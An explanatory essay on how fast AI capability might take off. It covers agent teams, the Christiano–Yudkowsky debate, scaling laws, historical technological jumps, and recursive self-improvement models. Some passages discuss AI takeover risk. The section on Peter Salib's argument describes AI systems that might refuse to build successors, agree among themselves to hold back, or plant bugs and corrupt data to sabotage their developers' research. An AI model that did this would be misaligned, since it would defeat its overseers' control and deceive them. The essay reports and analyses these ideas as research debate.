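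A specialised system can compare very well with others when the budget is small enough. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver without a neural network that searches for the short program that best explains the examples. It solved 13 per cent of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times cheaper than the leading contest entries of 2025 with similar scores. General models had passed 50 per cent by the end of 2025, at a dollar or more per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined their solver with the contest's best neural entry of 2025, the combination scored 32 per cent, more than either scored alone.

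### Are teams of agents a point for Drexler?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. According to the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reported that the company used 10,000 agents. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes the company as saying that the agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

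Anthropic used a smaller team on Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had fully translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher wrote the complete version in 11 days.

This looks a lot like Drexler's picture, because many limited workers divide a job and a separate program that none of them controls checks the result. A long proof suits this arrangement because it breaks into smaller statements. One agent can prove a statement while another assumes it, and neither needs to know how the other works. Writing Ngo's essay on Drexler was the opposite kind of job, since every paragraph depended on a shifting impression of the whole. Most office work probably falls between the two.

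The checking also bears out Drexler's claim that people can test a part without understanding it. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, and the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library certified it within a day. Their steps, listed in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), included confirming that the code proves the right statement and running several independent checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a second, separately written checker accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. His guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still took thirteen of the main steps on trust from the Lean code.

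But the workers are copies of a general model, not the specialised systems Drexler forecast in 2019. Mostly, only their instructions make one a critic and another a prover, and they don't come from a market of specialised suppliers. Large teams also seem unnecessary for most problems, since Leech and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's October results used too little computation for a 10,000-agent effort on each. The teams are therefore evidence against Drexler's forecast and for his later advice to give copies of a general model limited jobs.

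Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so they also make worse critics of each other than the systems from rival suppliers that Drexler wanted. In mathematics, Lean makes up for this by rejecting a flawed proof even when every agent has missed the flaw, but there is no such check for a business plan.

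## General systems that improve by steps

General systems could reach AGI in two ways. One company might train a system far more capable than any before it, or everybody's systems might get somewhat better each year until the best of them can do almost everything. Christiano set out the case for the gradual path in a 2018 essay.

### Why a slightly worse version comes first

On this view, somebody will probably build a slightly less capable AI system before anybody builds an extraordinarily capable one, because worse versions of a machine are easier to make. Most technologies combine many small inventions, and a product that lacks a few of them usually still works, though less well.

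Christiano then adds the premise that the slightly worse system would change the world almost as much as the better one, producing nearly as much economic growth and military power. Without this premise, the early versions could have so little effect that nobody outside the laboratory noticed them.

The last premise is competition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can raise $20 billion to train a system that would let it take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have spent $10 billion on a less powerful system that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If many companies are looking for such opportunities, they should find the big ones well before anyone can train a system capable of taking over the world.

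Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known defender of sudden takeoff, commented on the essay section by section in 2021 and then debated it with its author, Paul Christiano. In that exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree more about whether weaker versions will matter than about whether they will exist.

Christiano's reasoning also applies beyond AGI. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is brilliant at it. At some point people working with AI will make progress twice as fast as they could without it. The pace might double again after six months, and again three months later. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take two years. Progress would speed up without a jump, but the series could be over before most parliaments had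 passed a law about it.

### A test based on world output

The common test of continuity comes from Christiano. Growth is continuous if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. An economy that passed the test could quadruple in five years, compared with about fifty years at today's pace.

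The research group AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to estimates of world output since prehistory, checking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. In its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, only two periods appear to fail, both before 3000 BC. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The earlier and less certain failure coincides with the beginning of farming. Figures that old are close to guesswork. Every later period passes, including the Industrial Revolution, so a future failure would be a sharper acceleration than any in the past 5,000 years.

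*a slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the test measures steepness rather than smoothness, so a perfectly smooth curve can fail it. Christiano replied with a simple case in which AI output triples every year and total output is the sum of AI and human output. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from equal to human output to three times as much, which takes the total from two times human output to four. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from about 1 per cent of human output to 100 per cent. Together with ordinary growth, this more than doubles the economy, so the case passes the test.

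If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. The economy has grown by perhaps a quarter over the previous four years, so this case fails the test that the economy must double over four years before it first doubles in one, even though growth has continued without any sudden jump.

In practice, AI and people may each be more productive with the other's help. Early AI would then raise growth sooner, which makes a pass more likely. Christiano expects this effect to matter a good deal, while a critic in the same discussion thinks it is small enough to ignore. Christiano nevertheless raised his probability of a failure from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. He put almost all of that on scenarios close to the line between passing and failing.

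By November 2026 Christiano had joined OpenAI's board. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so a superintelligence in 2027 would arrive before the economic upheaval that Christiano's 2018 essay put first. The world might still technically pass the essay's test, because factories and power stations take time to build, and output could double over four years and later in a single year, all after the superintelligence arrived. But Christiano expected the economic change to give people a warning, and in this scenario it would not.

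### Scaling laws

The main technical reason to expect steady progress is the scaling law, a regular relation between the compute that developers spend on pretraining and the loss they get. Its usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which no predictor can remove because text is partly unpredictable. However clever the model, it can't be sure what a novelist will call the next character. The remaining term is the reducible loss.

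With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute reduces it to 0.79 of its original value, and a thousand times reduces it to 0.71. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million. If effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, the reducible loss falls by 11 to 16 per cent a year.

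In 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted a power law relating loss to compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, that held over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. They assumed no irreducible loss. DeepMind researchers included an irreducible loss in 2022, and their fit implies an exponent nearer 0.15, at which ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent. The power-law form is therefore better established than its constants. The law is still useful for planning, as OpenAI showed when it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

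A scaling law describes how a given method improves with more compute. It can't rule out a better method that changes the law's constants, and it would not by itself have predicted the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026. A steady long-run trend depends on algorithmic progress also arriving in many small steps, which is Christiano's premise about engineering.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

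The skills people buy a model for can appear suddenly even while its loss falls smoothly. For example, a model that gets each step of a calculation right 80 per cent of the time will get all twenty steps of a long calculation right about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent 82 per cent. Someone who sees only the finished calculations will think the model gained the ability suddenly, within a release or two.

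Researchers argued for several years about whether such jumps were real. In 2022 a group from Google and other institutions called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens, including several kinds of arithmetic. The next year Stanford researchers replied that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92 per cent of the cases they found in one big collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement looked smooth.

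The Stanford reply is right about many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. A customer needs every digit of an invoice to be right, which is what all-or-nothing scoring measures. The reply also doesn't explain every jump. In 2024 researchers at Tsinghua University found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

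A smooth loss curve is good evidence about average ability but weak evidence about when any one skill will appear. This is compatible with Christiano's argument as long as different skills jump at different times. Yudkowsky thinks they might jump together, and pointed to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when many skills seemed to "click" at once.

### What happened with other technologies

If technologies often jump, Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version comes first is doubtful. AI Impacts spent several years looking for such jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the method. For each trend, the researchers extended past progress as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of earlier progress each new record represented. They called a jump large if it represented more than a hundred years of progress, and robust if, in their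 judgement, it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

They examined about 38 trends (Grace gives both 37 and 38) and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. Five more caused robust jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 events departed from trends that were too noisy or too short for the departure to mean much.

| Event | What jumped |
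|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships |
| First and second working transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
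| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction |

Trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress. About a third of the trends had a large jump, but the team had deliberately sought out trends that people suspected of jumping, so this share is at best an upper limit for technology in general.

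The causes of sudden jumps in technology are more useful to know than the number of jumps. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years but could not cross the Atlantic. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. By 1919, when planes could make the trip, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped, even though range and speed had improved gradually, because planes could not set a record until they had enough range. Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, along with new physics and a huge increase in spending. Explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

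Jumps were also more common in things that people were not mainly trying to improve. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. This fits Christiano's view that intense effort makes progress smoother. Many programmers competed for decades to write the best chess program, and Grace found that progress in chess was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out. (The group's other account dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at just over five years.) AlexNet, the network that started the current AI boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images.

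Two findings complicate the case for gradual progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be the start of a faster trend rather than a one-off. The size of a jump also depends on the curve one expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead on an ordinary extrapolation, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one assumes ship sizes were already on an ever-steepening curve. Anyone who expects AI progress to accelerate will see fewer discontinuities in the same data than someone who expects a steady rate.

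AI Impacts concluded in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that none of the arguments it had seen justified thinking a large jump in progress was more likely for AGI than for technology as a whole, where such jumps are rare. It still considered the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

### From apes to humans

The best-known argument that AGI will differ from other technologies comes from human evolution. According to *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, the first rat-like animals took about fifty million years to evolve into something like a chimpanzee, but the step from there to humans took only about five million years and very minor changes to the brain. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery. Yet they have far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on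 the world.

Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and offspring, not usefulness, so an animal's ability to do science could change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they will build the useful chimpanzee-like system that evolution did not produce. AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains. The group also argues that if extra computation brought outsized gains, developers would be using huge amounts of it well before they reached AGI, as they now are.

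Yudkowsky replies that, whatever caused the jump in ability between chimpanzees and humans, it shows that a small change to some designs can open up a vast range of abilities. Few genes separate the two species, yet the human brain, which evolved for chipping stone and outwitting rivals, later designed nuclear reactors without evolving new machinery. AI researchers might come across a design like this.

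In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet seen a system more general than the shallow pattern-matchers of the day but less general than humans. Companies now sell many such systems, and customers use them for tasks they weren't specifically trained to do. This is evidence for Christiano's position, although it doesn't rule out a sharp jump in capability later.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, looks like a jump that researchers produced on purpose. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go without a handicap. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. In DeepMind's tests, it won 494 of 495 games against other programs, so no rival was close behind.

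Christiano thinks people overrate the jump in Go, which he estimates at a few years of progress. Small teams and lone programmers had written the best Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem, and a field makes easy gains when it first receives serious funding. He expects the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time anyone nears AGI, so no newcomer will be able to surprise it in this way.

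Yudkowsky found a gap in this reply, which is that an industry can spend trillions in total and still neglect the area where the decisive method lies. Somebody could then invest a billion dollars there before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Something similar happened with models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024, with large gains in mathematics, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. So a rich industry can overlook a powerful method, but it copied this one quickly, and a lead of months matters much less than a lead like AlphaGo's, unless progress is extremely fast.

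### A missing final component

AI may remain limited until someone finds a last ingredient, just as a machine missing one part may not work at all. Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is Bitcoin, because no earlier currency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas had 10 per cent of its transactions. He also mentions AI systems that start to work only after someone discovers a trick for stabilising their training.

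Christiano agrees that single projects often go from failure to success like this, but he expects it to be rare at the frontier, where the best teams have already found the easy improvements. AI Impacts considers the related idea that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm, and replies that many simple inventions have not caused large jumps.

The transformer, one of Yudkowsky's own examples, took effect gradually. It is the network design behind modern language models and probably the most important single invention in recent AI. When Google researchers introduced it in 2017, it raised the best score on a standard English-to-German translation test by about two points on a hundred-point scale. Its larger effects came over years, as developers trained bigger versions.

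Copying is another supposed source of suddenness, since a company with one AGI could soon run a million. But a company can copy any software, and the new program usually replaces one that was slightly worse. AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a jump but can't create one. (Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improvement to a nuclear pile going critical is a separate argument, about feedback.)

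### What each side has to assume

Christiano's argument holds only if weaker versions work, people can use them widely, competitors have already invested heavily, and the stronger version arrives years rather than days later. Yudkowsky can grant that weaker versions will exist, and largely does, because takeoff could still be sudden in its effects if any of the other conditions failed.

A sudden jump in ability requires a small technical step that opens up a wide range of skills, and no rival can have taken most of that step already. Slow adoption of weaker AI would not produce such a jump, although it would leave people less prepared for one.

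Yudkowsky expects slow adoption in any case. He argues that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so a faster designer would barely affect output. He expects output to stay near its trend until an AI is capable enough to get round such obstacles. Output has stayed near its trend so far, even as AI has transformed mathematics and programming. This supports his view of adoption, though the broad usefulness of unfinished systems supports Christiano's view of what engineers can build.

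The competition premise has a mixed record. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the value of OpenAI's coding model would start below $10 million a year and double every year. The market for coding tools grew much faster, and by late 2025 Anthropic's tool alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode the profit margins of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but its margins rose even though some of the world's richest companies were designing rival chips.

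## The argument that self-improvement runs away

Takeoff could be sudden even if no single improvement to AI is large, as long as each improvement makes the next one come sooner. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

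### Good's argument, step by step

Good left some of the steps unstated. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself.
4. Designing better machines gets harder no faster than the designers improve. (This premise carries the weight.)
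5. The machines use their ability to design successors, and nothing stops them.
6. So machine intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the assumption about difficulty the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, there could still be an endless series of better machines, but the improvements might shrink. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

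The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if a more intelligent system isn't always a better designer. To answer the second objection, Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires only an ability that helps a system build systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. Other abilities grow explosively only if they increase along with it, so the loop could produce systems that are much better at AI research than at diplomacy.

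Good's argument includes no estimate of how long any of this takes. Chalmers allows "soon" to mean within decades. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made a separate argument about speed. He supposed that AIs design the computers they run on. If they always need two years of their own working time to double computer speed, each doubling takes half as many calendar months as the one before. But a faster machine need not have better ideas, and physics eventually limits both speed and intelligence.

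People often quote Good's remark that the first such machine is the last invention anyone need make, but they tend to leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo includes the condition.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thinking

Good was certain that self-improvement would run away, while *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. The paper introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and engineers use k for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

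That was slow because a few of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two things matter: whether each round more than pays for the next, and how long a round takes. An AI company can change its software in days, but a new chip factory takes years. (Yudkowsky offers the reactor as a simple case and not as evidence, since uranium doesn't look for the best investment.)

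If k for AI is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and a million copies of a mathematician as good as John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one copy would. If k is just above 1, AI adds to growth much as human inventions have, only faster. If k is far above 1 and the rounds of improvement are short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

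Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, mainly on the evidence of human evolution. He argues that going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains can't have become drastically harder for evolution to find. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their own brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could.

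This is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, because the problems that are hard for natural selection may be quite different from those that are hard for engineers. Scaling laws fit the fizzle better, because each further cut in loss takes far more compute. But better methods can shift those laws, and a small cut in loss can bring a big gain in useful skill, so the laws don't establish the value of k either.

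Yudkowsky makes one clear improvement to Good's argument. Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but a self-improvement loop requires far less. An AI that was very good at computer science could start one while it was still poor at other tasks, such as persuading people.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

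dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which a system's intelligence changes. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's crossover is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself.

After crossover, O should grow with I. If it grows in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence rises by the same percentage every year. If R falls, that percentage increases over time. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. The formula is true by definition, so the outcome depends on how R changes, which is also the subject of Good's unstated premise.

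Bostrom expected R to stay constant or fall around human level, because a new AI might read the whole internet, run on far more hardware or benefit from one last missing insight. He therefore thought a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, reasonably objects that developers can gain from reading the internet and buying more hardware only once, and would surely do so before AI reached human level. Developers did both with language models that were still much worse than people at most jobs.

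The guide also shows how weak a feedback loop can be before crossover. Suppose Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes strong only when a company's product does most of the work of making the product.

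### Three things people call self-improvement

In the most literal form of self-improvement, a system rewrites its own design and keeps the same memories and goals. Yudkowsky's early idea of a "seed AI" was of this kind. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, calls this the hard version and suggests that it may be impossible with neural networks. A network's knowledge is spread across billions of values, and nobody knows how to move it all intact into a different design. Some current systems modify the code around a network, which is much easier.

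Good instead described a machine that builds its successor. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and wrote "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Chalmers also describes each generation of machines creating the next. A successor may not share its maker's memories or goals, particularly if the maker trains it from scratch.

Drexler and Christiano mostly have in mind the automation of a whole research enterprise. No system has to improve itself, or even have information about which system it is helping to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a version in which the amount of hardware stays constant and software improvements alone sustain the feedback loop.

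Yudkowsky's 2013 paper deliberately covers all of these meanings, and also includes an AI that earns money to rent more computers. Bostrom's crossover best fits the first two, because it concerns one system whose own actions drive its improvement.

AI researchers now usually have the automated enterprise in mind. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually does the research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth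 than the company researchers. The team invited 182 people and found some of the participants through personal recommendations, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

### One project or a whole economy

If AI improves AI, the gains might stay with one project or spread to everybody. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They gave the name "foom" to an AI's very rapid rise through self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson accepted that AI would eventually improve AI very quickly, but expected the growth to be spread across an economy in which many firms trade innovations.

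The growth of nations is a strong precedent for Hanson's side. Although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't move further and further ahead, because ideas cross borders and poorer countries can import them cheaply. An inventor also usually earns more by selling an invention widely than by keeping it. If AI projects work similarly, each will get most of its improvements from the others.

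Yudkowsky cites the split between humans and chimpanzees as a precedent. Human ancestors moved steadily ahead because their genetic improvements could not pass to chimpanzees. AI projects might be just as isolated if they keep their methods secret or if their designs are too different for one project's improvements to work in another. A seven-day lead could then become decisive, because the leader would gain far more in its last week than in all the weeks before. Yudkowsky favours this outcome mostly because he expects very high returns. He concedes that Hanson could be right about designs becoming more alike.

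Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself. Without using centuries of human knowledge of the game, it became stronger than the earlier version, which had used it. This seriously weakened the idea that accumulated human knowledge protects against sudden gains. But language models, which have gone much further towards AGI, depend on accumulated human knowledge.

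Hanson's prediction that AI designs would be similar has held up well, since the leading companies all train large networks by similar methods, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning models within months. Secrecy favours Yudkowsky's view, because a method that nobody outside the company has seen is harder to copy. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. A company has more to lose by selling such an AI if it is speeding up the company's own research.

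### Is there a critical threshold?

In 2022 Christiano argued against the reactor comparison in a discussion with Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague. The comparison suggests that a loop either dies away or takes off, and that one more discovery could make it take off. Christiano saw improving AI as one of many things people do, and saw no reason for AI to be unusually good at it. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research.

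In Christiano's view, research already produces increasing returns, so k is above 1 long before takeoff. Progress starts out slow by human standards and speeds up over years as AI takes over more of the work, first writing mediocre code and later running experiments. Forecasters can therefore estimate the speed of takeoff from the progress human researchers are making now. Christiano expects that by the time AI has doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, and most likely about a trillion.

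Soares replied that his view did not depend much on self-improvement. He expected AI to cross a threshold like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, and to gain many abilities at once when it did. A threshold for self-improvement might come first in a cleanly designed mind, but today's networks are large and opaque, and he thought they might become dangerous without rewriting themselves. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky had earlier confused the two thresholds. Another participant added that founding a new science is an all-or-nothing step, and that people founded most of the sciences within a few centuries, with the same brains as their ancestors.

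This is a big concession because, if the threshold is about general ability, the case for it rests on the comparison with apes, and Good's feedback loop only adds to what happens after the threshold is crossed.

Christiano seems right that a self-improvement loop needs no critical point, but gradual automation can still speed up research abruptly near the end. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly and people can't do theirs any faster. Research then goes twice as fast when half the work is automated, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. An outsider could easily mistake this late acceleration for a threshold.

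His expectation that AI research would be nothing special has held up less well. Much of AI research is programming, where checkable answers have helped AI improve especially fast. The self-improvement loop may therefore speed up while AI is still mediocre at much other work. This would result from how developers train the models and wouldn't require machines to have a special talent for improving themselves.

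### What is the "self"?

A recent objection also starts from the dependence on checkable answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is that improves. Being good at code doesn't mean that models have the other abilities research needs. A closed loop with no new input may just repeat itself. Teams of agents don't add much variety either, since they are usually copies of one model.

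Salvaggio's best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at almost everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had clearly failed.

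The objection is strong against a sealed system that marks its own work, but weaker against an automated research enterprise, which constantly gets new information from outside. Experiments fail, customers complain, and an AI can't lower its pretraining loss by being persuasive. But somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the study suggests that last summer's agents were bad at this. Salvaggio has found a part of the work that people still do, which slows the loop for now. One study of agents from a single summer can't establish whether AI can learn to do that part too.

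### Would an AI fear its successors?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib accepts that self-improvement may be technically easy but argues that AI systems would avoid it. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with their own, and Salib points out that an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable successor.

Copying the goal to the new system doesn't solve the problem, because training can produce a different goal from the one the developer rewards. Suppose a system trained to make paper clips has come to value bending metal. It trains a better system with the same rewards, but the new one discovers that casting clips is quicker and comes to value casting, which makes it a dangerous rival to the first system.

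Salib expects AI to become able first to see this danger, then to improve itself, and only later to give a successor the right goals. His reason is that most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI and nobody has solved the problem of goals. An AI at about human level would therefore work on that problem before improving itself, and progress would level off for a time, at least if AI had any influence over it. Salib thinks a few such systems could also agree to hold back, perhaps by showing each other their code.

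Salib disputes the assumption that machines will use their ability to design successors, not the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had already listed disinclination among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky set reluctant machines aside to ask how fast a willing one could improve itself, though his theory holds that most AI systems would avoid changes that alter their goals. Salib's argument follows naturally from that claim.

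Salib's argument applies best to a single agent that pursues its own goals and decides for itself whether to build a successor. In an automated research enterprise, the company makes that decision. Salib admits that people could push AI past human level themselves, and that his argument doesn't cover narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals.

Events so far also count against the plateau. Salib says GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should fear a better one. Yet according to Salvaggio, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. Anthropic's work includes building Claude's successors. Perhaps current models have no strong goals of their own, or perhaps training has made them willing to help regardless. More capable systems might behave differently, but Salib suggests that they could plant bugs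 and corrupt data to stop people from building better AI. A company whose AI was secretly sabotaging its research would already have lost control of it.

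## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for research, which turns Good's unstated premise into a number that somebody could measure. Charles Jones, an economist, published it in 1995 to explain why economies grow at a steady rate while the number of researchers keeps rising. Applied to AI software, it is

dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computation yields, and dS/dt is the rate at which S rises. R is research effort, the number of human or AI researchers at work. The constant k only sets the units and is not the k of Yudkowsky's reactor.

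The two exponents determine whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades. λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, developers can delete the duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they have to find a harder improvement. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

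Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

As long as people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire, and each rise in S drags the growth rate down. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R, with a new constant c, gives

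g = c × S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is greater than 1, and falls if r is less than 1.

r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Fully automating research is not enough to cause an explosion, because at r = 1 each doubling of effort doubles efficiency only once, which supplies the next doubling of effort and keeps growth at a constant rate.

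### Two worked cases

Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Take β = 1, so λ = r, and suppose the first doubling after full automation takes three months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 26 days | 19.5 months |
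| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 17 months | 7.6 years |
| Long run | Infinite efficiency after about 23 months | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

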